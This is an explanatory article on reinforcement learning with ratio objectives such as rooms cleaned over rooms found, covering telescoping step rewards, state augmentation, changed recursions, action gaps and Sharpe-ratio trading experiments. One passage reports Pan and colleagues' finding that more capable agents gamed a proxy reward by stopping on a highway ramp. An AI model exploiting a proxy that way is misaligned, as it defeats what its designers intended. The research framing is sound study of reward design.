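# Ratio rewards in reinforcement learning: how a changing denominator weakens the learning signal, and how to repair it

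## Rewards, learned values and objectives that are fractions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to what happens, and it is the agent's only guide to what the designer wants. Often the designer measures success as a fraction, such as the share of attempts that succeed, parcels delivered per hour, or rooms cleaned out of rooms found. Using such a fraction as the reward can go wrong when the denominator changes while the agent is still acting, because the reward after each step then depends on the denominator as well as on what the agent just did.

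Suppose a cleaning robot starts in one dirty room of a house it has never seen. At each step, it can clean a dirty room it has found or search for a new one, which may fail. Let D be the number of rooms it has found, including the starting room, and N the number it has cleaned, so D begins at 1 and N at 0. The run ends after a set number of steps, and the robot's score is N/D. A robot that has found eight rooms and cleaned six of them scores 0.75.

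### States, policies and returns

The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as which rooms the robot has found, which of those are clean, where the robot is, and how many steps remain. Parts of the state may be hidden from the robot, such as the number of rooms still behind closed doors. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions, often a probability for each action in each state ("with a dirty room at hand, clean with probability 0.8, otherwise search"). An episode is one run from start to finish.

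What the robot tries to make large is the return, the sum of the rewards that follow a given step. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 today, and after 17 steps 0.84, so discounting favours an agent that gets on with the job. When the length of the episode is known, the designer can set γ to 1 and the return becomes a plain sum.

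The value function gives the expected return from a state if the robot follows its policy. The Q-function gives the expected return if the robot first takes a particular action in that state and then follows its policy. Suppose for now that the robot gets a reward of 1 for each room it cleans, and that in some state the expected return is 3.2 if it cleans now and 3.0 if it searches. If the policy chooses each with probability 0.5, the expected return from that state is 3.1. An action's advantage is its expected return minus this average, so cleaning has an advantage of 0.1 and searching has an advantage of −0.1.

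Some algorithms learn the Q-function and choose the action with the highest estimated value. Others use the policy gradient, adjusting the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return, which in practice makes actions with a positive advantage more probable. Estimates of that direction are noisy because chance strongly affects the return of a single episode. Murphy describes the usual remedy of learning a value function alongside the policy and subtracting its prediction from the return. The learned value function is called the critic, and the combination is an actor-critic method. Q-function methods and actor-critic methods depend heavily on learned values.

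### Why learned values are approximate

In a small enough world, the robot could keep a table with one number for each state. But twenty rooms, each undiscovered, dirty or clean, already make about 3.5 billion combinations, not counting the robot's position. *Learning the Target Network in Function Space* (2024) explains that in problems of that size, researchers fit a function with adjustable parameters instead of storing a separate number for each state. In deep reinforcement learning, this function is a neural network with many layers. Researchers use a network because it can apply what it learned in states with six of eight rooms clean to states with six of nine clean, but correcting its prediction for one state also changes its predictions for others.

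The approximation error is the difference between the learned estimate and the true value. It can come from too little data or from a network that cannot represent the true values. Whether it leads to a worse choice of action depends on the action gap, the difference in true value between the best action in a state and the next best. If cleaning is worth 3.2 and searching 3.0, the gap is 0.2. Cleaning still has the higher estimate if each estimate is off by less than 0.1, even if the errors point in opposite directions. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) gives the general form of this bound, in which an error of size Λ in the scores can change the preferred action only in states where the gap is at most 2Λ.

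So small gaps look dangerous, and *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) proposes learning rules that widen them for this reason. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) explains that where the gap is small, the agent confuses the two actions more easily, but loses little reward each time. The total loss depends on how many such decisions an episode contains, since a robot that makes a small mistake at every step can still end up with a poor score.

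The size of the gap between action values does not by itself determine whether an agent learns, either. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019), an agent had to learn to walk left along a chain of 50 states with rewards only at the two ends. When neighbouring states shared parameters, low discount factors led to failure, and the common explanation was that heavy discounting makes the gaps too small. But multiplying all rewards by 100, which also multiplied the gaps by 100, changed little. Adding 100 to every action value, which made the gaps tiny in relative terms, also changed little. The researchers proposed instead that the gaps differed too much from one state to another, and a method that evened them out made low discount factors work far better. A plausible reading is that errors scale with the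 rewards, so a single network struggles to resolve large differences in some states and minute ones in others. This matters for fractions, where a step can be worth a lot early in an episode and little later on.

### Why designers like fractions

A ratio objective has the form N/D, where both N and D can depend on what the agent does. Its main advantage is that it makes tasks of different sizes comparable. For example, a count of four clean rooms does not show whether the agent has cleaned a whole cottage or a small part of a hotel, but the fraction of rooms cleaned does. A ratio that measures a share of a whole also stays between 0 and 1, which is a convenient range for a network to predict.

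Researchers also report results as fractions, so it is natural to want to train on the same measures. In robot navigation, the success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent stops close enough to its goal, typically within 3 metres according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026). A stricter variant multiplies each success by the length of the shortest path and divides by the length of the path the agent took, so a robot that walks 20 metres to a goal 10 metres away by the shortest path scores 0.5. *RoboTron-Nav* (2025) reports the percentage of a building's rooms that the agent visited.

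Other ratios compare what the agent gains with the resources it uses. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Surveillance Tasks*, mention a cleaning robot that should collect more trash while saving energy. They define efficiency as accumulated reward divided by accumulated cost. This is the average reward per step if every step costs 1, or the reward per unit of time if the cost is time. Earlier, von Essen and Jobstmann (2011), in *Synthesizing Systems with Optimal Average-Case Behavior for Ratio Objectives*, treated a server's incoming requests as bad events and its handled requests as good ones, and looked for the system with the lowest long-run ratio of bad to good. They added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

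A ratio can be averaged over many episodes in two ways, and they can give very different results. Suppose that in half its episodes the robot finds one room and cleans it, and in the other half it finds nine and cleans one. The mean of its scores is about 0.56, but over one episode of each kind it cleans 2 rooms out of 10, which is 0.2. Von Essen and Jobstmann compute the ratio for each run and take its expected value. Researchers studying tasks that follow one another without end often divide expected reward by expected duration instead, as in the methods that *Adaptive Utility Optimization for Stochastic Renewal Systems* (2026) reviews. The cleaning robot gets a score at the end of each episode, so the mean of the scores is the relevant average.

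None of this fits standard algorithms directly, because they maximise a sum of per-step rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Network Control with Application-Driven Objectives* (2025) describes this problem for a rate, 1/T, which is not a sum over steps even though the elapsed time T is. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) changes the states and rewards so that ordinary methods apply. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, keep the rewards and change how the algorithm combines them. To compute a mean, their method keeps a running sum and a running count, and divides only at the end. The robot's N and D are two such running numbers. A designer using an ordinary algorithm still has to turn N/D into a reward for each step, and much of what follows depends on which reward they choose.

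### Three ways a denominator can vary

"The denominator changes" can describe quite different situations, and only one of them is the cause of the trouble with the robot.

The robot's own searching raises D from 1 at the start of an episode to perhaps 8 by the end.

A denominator can also differ between episodes or tasks but stay fixed within each one. If the designer had divided by the total number of rooms in the house, the divisor would be 5 in one house and 12 in the next, and the agent could not change it. Benchmark designers seem to choose divisors with some care. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a test for robots on long tasks, reveals some instructions only during the episode. Unlike a score based on "rooms found so far", its completion score divides by the number of subgoals listed in advance in the episode's specification, including those the robot has not yet been told about. *PAIR* (2026),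 a household-robot benchmark, scores all methods on the same planned subtasks so that the comparison is fair. Such divisors are also used in training. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) divides the reward by problem size for an agent that tunes the settings of a search algorithm. On problems of size 100, the agent then found good policies early in training much more often, although its performance later diverged.

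Finally, a divisor can drift during training. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) subtracts the mean from each agent's returns and divides by their standard deviation, recomputing both every epoch (one round of training). Multiplying all the rewards by a positive factor or adding a constant to them therefore does not affect a standard policy-gradient learner. Drift can still cause problems for a critic trained on old rewards when the rewards change. A review of rewards that change during training, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), found no general result that links the speed of the change to the stability of learning.

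Dividing the reward by a number that stays constant throughout an episode scales the returns of all the robot's options in that house by the same factor, so the best plan stays the best. If the number changes during the episode, the best plan may change too.

### A wrong optimum and a weak signal

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward an agent trains on and what its designer wants. Most writers use the term for a reward whose optimum is wrong, so that the agent that scores best does something the designer dislikes. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine such rewards, each a proxy for the true objective, in four simulated settings. Some proxies weighted the designer's concerns wrongly, some measured a concern by the wrong quantity, and some measured it over too small an area. In one setting, the designer wanted short commutes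 and the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge, which kept the highway fast but left their own passengers stuck. Performance on the true objective suffered in five of the nine cases, and more capable agents often did worse on it than less capable ones.

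A reward can also fail when its optimum is the intended behaviour, because the agent cannot learn from it in reasonable time. Pan and colleagues would not call this misspecification, but the designer still doesn't get the intended behaviour. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, generated about 10 million random rewards for a small grid world and kept the roughly 5,000 whose optimum was exactly the behaviour they wanted. Agents trained on these rewards learned at very different speeds. In a second test, on a chain of 60 states, they compared a reward of 1 at the goal with a penalty of 1 for every step. Under both, the best policy is to head straight for the goal. The action gap was about 0.0024 with the goal reward and 0.0485 with the penalty, and the agent with the penalty learned faster. The penalty also steers the agent away from actions it has already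 tried, so the larger gap may not be the only reason for the faster learning.

Research on language models separates the two faults most clearly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) call a reward accurate if it ranks outputs in the same order as the true objective. The speed of policy-gradient learning, however, depends on the variance of the reward over the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. If those outputs all earn nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero. The researchers proved that, other things equal, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower limit tenfold. A policy can therefore learn more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward than from a rather inaccurate one. The proofs assume exact gradients, which are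 unavailable in practice, but experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters gave similar results. Multiplying a reward by a constant also changes its variance, so the researchers normalised rewards before comparing them.

Suppose that after training on N/D the robot cleans its first room and then never searches again. Whether a perfect learner would also stop searching determines what needs fixing. If it would, the robot may have learned that a small D protects a perfect score. The reward then has the wrong optimum, and a better learner would stop searching sooner. If a perfect learner would keep searching, the benefit of searching may be too small for the critic to distinguish from its own errors. More data or a larger network should then help, and so might a reward with the same optimum but a larger difference in return between searching and stopping.

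## How a ratio turns into rewards for single steps

The score N/D is one number for a whole episode, but a standard algorithm needs a reward after each step. Some natural ways to spread the score over the steps favour behaviour that ends with a worse score.

### Four ways to pay

Let F stand for the ratio N/D, with F₀ its value at the start, F₁ its value after one step and Fₖ its value at the end of an episode of k steps. The designer could use any of these rewards:

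- End payment: Fₖ after the last step, and nothing before.
- Level payment: the current value of F after every step.
- Gain payment: ΔN/D after every step, where ΔN is the number of rooms the robot cleaned in that step and D is the number it has found so far.
- Change payment: F after the step minus F before it.

Suppose an episode has four steps, every search finds one room, and the robot may also wait. It starts, as before, with one dirty room. The total reward for three plans is then:

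| | Clean, search, clean, search | Search, search, clean, clean | Search, clean, clean, wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| End payment | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Level payment | 3.17 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Gain payment | 1.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Change payment | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The end reward is the designer's score, and the change reward matches it for every plan. The level and gain rewards are both highest for the robot that finishes on a search and leaves a room dirty, and lower for the robot that leaves no room dirty.

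The level reward adds up the ratio over time, which would suit a hotel that wants its known rooms clean throughout the day. The gain reward rewards early cleaning too much because D is small at the start. For example, two robots can both end with a perfect score after cleaning eight rooms, but one that finds and cleans them one after another receives a total of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8, about 2.72, while one that finds all eight before cleaning any receives 1.

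The change payment works because each intermediate ratio appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(F₁ − F₀) + (F₂ − F₁) + … + (Fₖ − Fₖ₋₁) = Fₖ − F₀

This is a telescoping sum. Since the robot starts at F₀ = 0, the total is the final score. If the starting room were already clean, F₀ would be 1 and every plan would earn 1 less, so their ranking would not change.

The end payment and the change payment also give the same action gaps. From step t onwards, the return is Fₖ with the end payment and Fₖ − Fₜ with the change payment. Fₜ is already fixed when the robot chooses its next action, so subtracting it lowers the value of every action equally. The practical difference is that the change payment rewards the robot for cleaning a room in the step when it cleans it, so the critic doesn't have to link a single final reward to actions taken many steps earlier.

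### What discounting does to the change payment

All of this assumes a discount factor of 1. With γ below 1, the intermediate ratios no longer cancel, and the discounted sum of the changes is

(1 − γ)(F₁ + γF₂ + … + γᵏ⁻²Fₖ₋₁) + γᵏ⁻¹Fₖ − F₀

The weights on F₁ to Fₖ add up to 1, so for a robot that starts at zero, the discounted return is a weighted average of the ratio over the whole episode. Discounting therefore makes a reward for changes in the ratio act partly like a reward for its level. With γ = 0.99 and 100 steps, the final score has a weight of 0.37. With 500 steps, the weight is below 0.01, and the robot is in effect maximising the ratio along the way. Even in the four-step example, a γ of 0.9 gives a return of 0.71 for cleaning each room at once and 0.51 for searching first, although both plans end with a ratio of 0.67.

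The same problem arises in *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (Nasrin, 2026), where an agent edits summaries of a dataset's shape. Nasrin considers a reward at the end and a reward for each improvement, and notes that the improvements telescope exactly only without discounting. One remedy is to give the reward only at the end. Another is to add a shaping reward of the form γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), where Φ is any function of the state. Under standard conditions, this leaves the best policy unchanged.

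With Φ = F, this reward is γFₜ₊₁ − Fₜ, and its discounted sum is γᵏFₖ − F₀, so the intermediate ratios cancel again. The robot then receives a small negative reward even when nothing happens. At F = 0.8 and γ = 0.99, the reward for each idle step is −0.008. Setting γ to 1 is simpler when the length of the episode is known.

### The change in a ratio

The change payment for a single step follows from a short calculation. Let F be the ratio before the step, ΔN and ΔD the increases in N and D during the step, and D the denominator after it. The old denominator was D − ΔD, so the old numerator was F·(D − ΔD), and the new numerator is F·(D − ΔD) + ΔN. Dividing this by D and subtracting F gives

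change in F = (ΔN − F·ΔD) / D

Suppose the robot has cleaned 5 of the 10 rooms it has found. If it cleans another known room, ΔN is 1 and ΔD is 0, so the ratio rises by 1/10, or 0.1. If it finds a new room, ΔN is 0 and ΔD is 1, so the ratio falls by 0.5/11, or about 0.045. Cleaning the new room afterwards adds 1/11, or about 0.091, so finding and cleaning it raises the ratio by about 0.045 in total.

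If the robot starts at 10/10, the same two steps cancel out. Finding a room lowers the score by 1/11, and cleaning it raises the score by 1/11, back to 1. In general, finding a room and then cleaning it adds (1 − F)/D, with D again counted after the search. A robot with a perfect score therefore can't gain by searching, and its score falls if it runs out of time before it can clean what it finds.

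The term F·ΔD is a penalty for each room found, and it grows with the fraction of found rooms the robot has already cleaned. The penalty is zero at 0/1, half a cleaned room at 5/10 and a whole cleaned room at 10/10. Even at 0/1, finding a room reduces a later reward, because the next cleaning will add 1/2 instead of 1. The gain payment leaves the penalty out, so its total in the table exceeds the final score whenever the robot finds rooms after it has started cleaning. A designer could also keep the penalty but fix its size in advance, and drop the division by D, since that division shrinks every reward as the robot finds more rooms.

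When a step or series of steps adds several rooms, the ratio rises only if ΔN/ΔD is greater than F. Any average behaves like this. A student's average mark rises only when the new mark is above it, so the same mark can raise one student's average and lower another's.

### Why the values stop adding up

Standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. This lets the agent ignore what it has already earned and choose the action that it expects to earn the most from the current state onward.

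Ratios don't add up in this way. If a robot at 5/10 finds two more rooms and cleans three, it ends at 8/12, and the size of that increase depends on the earlier counts as well as on what the robot did afterwards. The best action can also depend on the past. Suppose four steps remain and all the rooms the robot has found so far are now locked. It can open a door to a single dirty room and clean it, or open a door to a wing of four dirty rooms and clean three of them.

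| Record so far | After the single room | After the wing |
|---|---|---|
| 2/10 | 3/11 = 0.27 | 5/14 = 0.36 |
| 9/10 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 12/14 = 0.86 |

The robot with the poor record should choose the wing and the robot with the good record should choose the single room, even though both face the same doors. If the robot's state includes only what its camera shows, the state is the same in both situations, so no policy can get both right.

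The remedy is to put N and D into the state. A robot that keeps a map of the rooms it has found and cleaned already has both. The ratio alone is not enough, since cleaning one room adds 0.5 at 1/2 but only 0.1 at 5/10. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and Baltieri, 2026) describes a strict test for compressed states. A compressed state must determine what the agent observes, including its reward, and the probabilities of the next compressed state. The current situation together with N and D passes this test, because two histories that agree on all three give the same probabilities for everything that follows.

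### The general method

*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, by Nägele, Olle and colleagues, generalises this remedy. Let x₀, x₁, … be the original rewards, and suppose the designer wants to maximise the expected value of some function f of all of them. The method keeps the same actions and changes two other things.

The new state consists of the original state and a summary hₜ of the rewards so far. After each step, a fixed rule updates the summary: hₜ₊₁ = u(hₜ, xₜ).

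The reward becomes the change in the objective,

rₜ = f(x₀, …, xₜ) − f(x₀, …, xₜ₋₁)

and the summary must hold enough information to compute it. The first reward is simply f(x₀).

Their main theorem states that for any policy that acts on the extended states, the expected sum of the new rewards equals the expected value of f:

E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₖ₋₁] = E[f(x₀, …, xₖ₋₁)]

The proof has two parts. First, every episode of the original problem corresponds to exactly one episode of the new problem, and if several original episodes correspond to the same new one, the new episode's probability is the sum of theirs. Second, the rewards within each episode telescope to f. The theorem holds for poor policies as well as the best one, and for random environments. Since the new problem is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, existing guarantees, such as the proof that Q-learning converges, apply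 to it directly.

For the mean and the Sharpe ratio (an investment's mean return divided by the standard deviation of its returns), the method needs only two or three numbers. The table adds the robot's ratio for comparison:

| Objective | Summary | Update after a step | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | sum S, count n, both starting at 0 | S + x, n + 1 | new S/n − old S/n |
| Sharpe ratio | mean m, mean square q, count n | average x into m and x² into q, n + 1 | new m/√(q − m²) − old m/√(q − m²) |
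| Robot's score | N, D | N + ΔN, D + ΔD | new N/D − old N/D |

The mean row corrects an error in the published table, which divides by n + 1 instead of n, so a first reward of 1 counts as 1/2. Over an episode of k steps, the published version gives the sum of the rewards divided by k + 1. This doesn't change how plans of equal length rank, but it slightly favours longer episodes. If every step earns 1, the result is 0.91 over ten steps and 0.99 over a hundred.

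The mean and the Sharpe ratio also need care at the start. The mean has no value before the first step, so the designer has to count it as 0. The Sharpe ratio is undefined after a single return, because one number has no spread. The robot's ratio is defined from the start because D starts at 1. It uses two numbers per step, ΔN and ΔD, whereas the method assumes a single reward x, but the proof also holds when x is a pair of numbers.

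An ordinary mean is a ratio like the robot's, but its denominator is a count that grows by exactly 1 at each step. ΔD is therefore always 1, and a new value x changes the mean by (x − old mean)/n. An agent rewarded for this change gets a positive reward only when x is above its old mean.

The agent could always use a list of every reward it has received as the summary, but that list grows with the length of the episode. Nägele and colleagues show that a fixed number of values is enough if the objective can be computed from a few running quantities, each updated by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking a maximum. Tang and colleagues point out that the median can't be computed this way.

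Other researchers have arrived at similar constructions. Peng, Tian and Fain extend the Bellman equation with the time and the rewards accumulated so far to maximise nonlinear functions of several running totals. For smooth functions, they use it to compute approximately optimal policies. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), the running total records how well the agent has kept to a constraint, and the reward includes the difference between a function's values at the old and new totals. An earlier method set the reward to minus infinity once the agent broke the constraint. The difference stays bounded and still telescopes, and the proofs rely on both properties.

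Tracking N and D adds a modest number of states. With up to 20 rooms, there are 230 possible pairs of N and D, so a table of values would grow by a factor of at most 230, and a neural network would need only two more inputs.

Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that an agent whose policy depends on past rewards needs rewards for as long as it operates, whereas an ordinary agent can do without them once it has finished learning. If the designer measured cleanliness during training with dust sensors that customers' homes lack, the robot can no longer keep N up to date.

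Estimating the missing rewards only partly solves the problem. In one of Vamplew and Foale's examples, the first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, the agent can then add 4 to either total, and its score is the smaller of the two totals. An agent that sees the first reward always scores 4, but one that uses the estimate (2, 2) picks the wrong total half the time and scores 2 on average. The second agent would do better on average with a different first action that guarantees a score of 3. The best policy may therefore depend on whether the agent can see its rewards. Vamplew and Foale recommend training with the estimates from the start if the real rewards will be missing later.

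### A test on the Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio is the best-studied ratio in this line of work. Traders use it because steady gains score higher than erratic ones. Its denominator, the spread of the returns, changes throughout the episode because every trading decision affects it. Earlier researchers trained agents on an approximation, the differential Sharpe ratio, whose step rewards can be added up.

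Nägele and colleagues compared the approximation with their exact version on an existing trading task. The agent divided its money each day among 11 sector indices of the S&P 500, using data from 2006 to 2021. In each of ten rounds, the researchers trained five agents on five years of data, evaluated them on the following year and tested the best one on the year after that. Each round started one year later than the previous one.

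| Average Sharpe ratio | Approximate reward | Exact reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training years | 10.51 ± 1.65 | 13.33 ± 1.14 |
| Evaluation years | 1.43 ± 0.18 | 1.35 ± 0.15 |
| Test years | 0.53 ± 0.26 | 0.51 ± 0.09 |

In the training years, the exact reward did clearly better, even though the researchers used settings that others had tuned for the approximate one. In the evaluation and test years, there was no significant difference. Nägele and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and the drop from above 10 to about 0.5 supports that explanation. The experiment shows that the telescoping reward makes an agent better at maximising the ratio it trains on, but in this market that didn't help with new data. The reward is more likely to help the cleaning robot in new houses if its designer can generate as many training houses as the robot needs.

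### Changing the recursion instead

Tang and colleagues keep the rewards and states unchanged but replace the Bellman equation. In the usual equation, the value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In theirs, each state has a set of statistics about the rewards still to come, and a rule computes them from the next reward and the next state's statistics. When the objective is the mean reward, the statistics are a count n and a sum s, both 0 at the end of the episode. Going backwards from the end, a step with reward x changes (n, s) to (n + 1, s + x), and the value of a state is s/n.

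A theorem guarantees that the new equation has a unique solution, up to differences the distance measure can't detect, if the combining rule always shrinks the distance between two different sets of statistics by at least a fixed factor. The plain count and sum used to compute a mean don't meet this condition under the usual distance, because adding the same amounts to both sets doesn't change the distance between them. This matters little in an episode of fixed length, because the calculation can start at the last step and work back. For tasks that never end, the theorem doesn't cover the mean.

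The experiments show that the choice of combining rule strongly affects behaviour. On a 3-by-4 grid, an agent that maximised its largest reward ignored the penalties for individual steps and took short routes, while an agent that maximised its mean reward looked for a high reward per step. In a simulated Moon landing, an agent that maximised the sum of its rewards minus their variance kept flying until the mission ended, because landing or crashing produces a large reward or penalty, which raises the variance. Only the small grid experiment used a plain mean, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well the method handles ratios in large problems.

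Tang and colleagues also repeated the trading experiment, and their method had the highest Sharpe ratio on the test years:

| Method | Test Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Changed recursion | 1.12 ± 0.92 |
| Exact reward with extended state | 0.48 ± 0.79 |
| Approximate reward | 0.29 ± 1.22 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over five random seeds. If the seeds are independent, the lead of 0.64 over the extended state has a standard error of about 0.54, so it is weak evidence. Tang and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.9 and tuned their settings for their own experiment. If they trained the extended-state agent with the same discount factor, its rewards no longer added up to the Sharpe ratio, as explained above, and the comparison put that agent at a disadvantage.

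The two groups disagree about whether to change the rewards or the recursion. Tang and colleagues object that redesigned rewards often require a larger state space, which can change the optimisation problem the agent faces. Nägele and colleagues had already criticised earlier methods that changed the recursion, because those methods required changes to each learning algorithm and mostly worked only in deterministic environments. In their appendix, however, Tang and colleagues call the two approaches complementary.

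The Q-learning version of the changed recursion picks the action with the best aggregate over the rewards still to come. The single room offers the cleaning robot one cleaned out of one found, and the wing offers three out of four, so if the robot compares only these future ratios, it always picks the single room. That is a mistake when its ratio so far is 2/10. Adding N and D to its state wouldn't help, because the recursion's statistics would still leave out the past.

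Randomness makes memory matter even in very small problems. Nägele and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 1 or −1 with equal probability. It then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Its score is the smaller of the two rewards. It should gamble after a 1 and take the 0 after a −1, for an expected score of −0.15. The best policy without memory has an expected score of −0.2. An earlier method by Wei Cui and Wei Yu, which changes only the recursion, gets −0.5.

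Cui and Yu designed their method for deterministic problems, so Nägele and colleagues also compared it with the extended state on small deterministic grids, where the score was the smallest reward along the way. The extended state gave an average final score of 0.21, against 0.15 for Cui and Yu's method, on grids of size 3, and −0.09 against −0.20 on grids of size 5. The two methods learned about equally fast. Tang and colleagues describe Cui and Yu's method as a special case of their own, so this result is slight evidence against the changed recursion, though it concerns a minimum and not a ratio.

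### The mean of the ratios and the ratio of the totals

Nägele and colleagues' theorem is about the expected value of f, so an agent rewarded at each step for the change in f maximises its average score over many episodes, E[N/D]. This differs from maximising the ratio of the totals, E[N]/E[D]. For the robot described earlier, which ends half its episodes at 1/1 and half at 1/9, the average score is 0.56 and the ratio of the totals is 0.2.

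The ratio of the totals is also an average of the scores, but it weights each episode by its number of rooms. The episode with nine rooms counts nine times as much as the episode with one, and 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2. The exact relation is

E[N]/E[D] = E[F] + Cov(F, D)/E[D]

where F is the final score and the covariance, Cov(F, D), is negative if episodes with many rooms tend to have low scores. If D is the same in every episode, the covariance is zero and the two measures agree.

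When D varies, the average score and the ratio of the totals can rank policies differently. Suppose a second robot always finds eight rooms and cleans four. Its average score is 0.5, slightly below the 0.56 of the robot above, so the change payment ranks it lower. The ratio of the totals ranks it higher, at 0.5 against 0.2, and it cleans four times as many rooms.

Vamplew and Foale describe the same choice in general terms. A designer can apply a nonlinear function to the totals of each episode, or to the averages of those totals over many episodes. Using each episode's totals suits a designer who cares about every individual result. A household with one robot, for example, presumably wants its house clean every time the robot runs. Averages are better suited to a designer who cares about the balance over many episodes, such as a company that runs a thousand robots and may care more about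 the share of all rooms that are clean.

An algorithm can also switch from one objective to the other without the designer noticing. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that one of their algorithms, whose policy chooses actions at random, in effect aggregates the expected rewards instead of taking the expected value of the aggregate. If a robot's algorithm averaged N and D over its episodes before dividing, it would optimize the 0.2 rather than the 0.56.

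The ratio of the totals is not the average of any score that a single episode could receive, so the change payment can't produce it, whatever function f the designer chooses. Methods for optimizing this ratio usually replace the fraction with a difference. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) does this for the Sharpe ratio of an investment that runs indefinitely. Each round of its method solves a problem in which a parameter sets the penalty for risk, then uses the Sharpe ratio of the solution as the parameter for the next round. The ratio rises each round and converges to the best possible value.

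## Why the signal shrinks as the denominator grows

The formula for the change in a ratio divides by D, so the same work earns less once the robot has found more rooms. Cleaning a known room raises the score by 0.1 at 5/10, but by only 0.01 at 50/100. A robot acting on the true values would clean the room in both cases, so any harm from the smaller reward comes from errors in the values the robot has learned.

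The reward for a step can differ from the action gap, though. With one step left, cleaning beats waiting by exactly 1/D, but earlier on, the gap also depends on how many rooms the robot will find later. Suppose the robot has cleaned 5 of the 10 rooms it has found, and it cleans one more instead of wasting the step. It then finds 90 more rooms and cleans them all. It ends at 96/100 instead of 95/100, so the extra room was worth 0.01. The robot received 0.1 for it at once, but because its ratio was higher, each later discovery lowered the ratio slightly more, and these extra drops added up to 0.09. With discounting, the gap is a weighted average of 1/D over the remaining steps, so a long episode in a large house has small gaps from the start. The calculations below use the last step, which is the simplest case, unless otherwise noted.

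### How much error a gap can absorb

Let g be the true value of cleaning minus the true value of waiting, and suppose that neither estimate is off by more than ε. The estimate for cleaning is then at least its true value minus ε, and the estimate for waiting is at most its true value plus ε. Subtracting one from the other gives

estimated lead of cleaning ≥ g − 2ε

If the gap g is greater than 2ε, cleaning always has the higher estimate, so a robot that picks the higher estimate cleans the room. If g is smaller than 2ε, the robot may underrate cleaning by ε and overrate waiting by ε, and then it waits. If g is exactly 2ε, the two estimates can tie. So if we know only the largest possible error, we can guarantee the right choice only when the gap is more than twice that error. With more than two actions, the same argument applies to the best action and each of the others.

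With an error of up to 0.03, the gap has to exceed 0.06:

| Rooms found | Gap at the last step | Smallest possible estimated lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.040 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| 17 | 0.059 | −0.001 |
| 100 | 0.010 | −0.050 |

The guarantee that the network ranks the actions correctly ends at the seventeenth room. This is a worst case, because errors that push both estimates the same way cancel out, so a network that overrates every action in a state by 0.03 still ranks them correctly.

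In *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Farahmand used the same condition to explain why agents often behave almost perfectly long before their value estimates are accurate. Once the error is below half the gap, reducing it further doesn't change the choice. On a chain of 500 states with a discount factor of 0.95, the value error after k rounds of computation fell like 0.95ᵏ, while the loss in performance fell roughly like 0.95 to the power 1.85k. At those rates, 50 rounds reduce the error to about 8% of its initial value and the loss to about 1%.

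Farahmand's theorem covers problems with two actions and assumes that the share of states with a gap between 0 and t is at most c·t^ζ, where a larger ζ means fewer states have small gaps. The performance loss is then at most a constant times ε^(1+ζ). *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* derives a similar bound for a different algorithm and proves that its exponent can't be improved.

How much this helps the robot depends on the houses. Suppose it trains equally often in houses of every size from 1 to 100 rooms, and has found every room by its last step. Then 91% of the gaps are 0.1 or less and 51% are 0.02 or less, so most of its choices are between actions of nearly equal value. The theorem's guarantee of fast improvement helps little until the error drops below 0.005, which is too small to change the robot's choice even at the smallest gap, 0.01.

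In a house with 100 rooms (D = 100), leaving one room dirty lowers the reward by only 0.01. But the robot can make that mistake many times, and if it leaves 40 rooms dirty, its reward is 0.6 instead of 1.

### How many trials a small gap needs

Suppose the robot estimates each action by averaging the returns from repeated trials, and that chance makes each return vary with a standard deviation of σ. After n trials of each action, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For the gap to be twice as large as that, the robot needs

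n = 8σ²/g²

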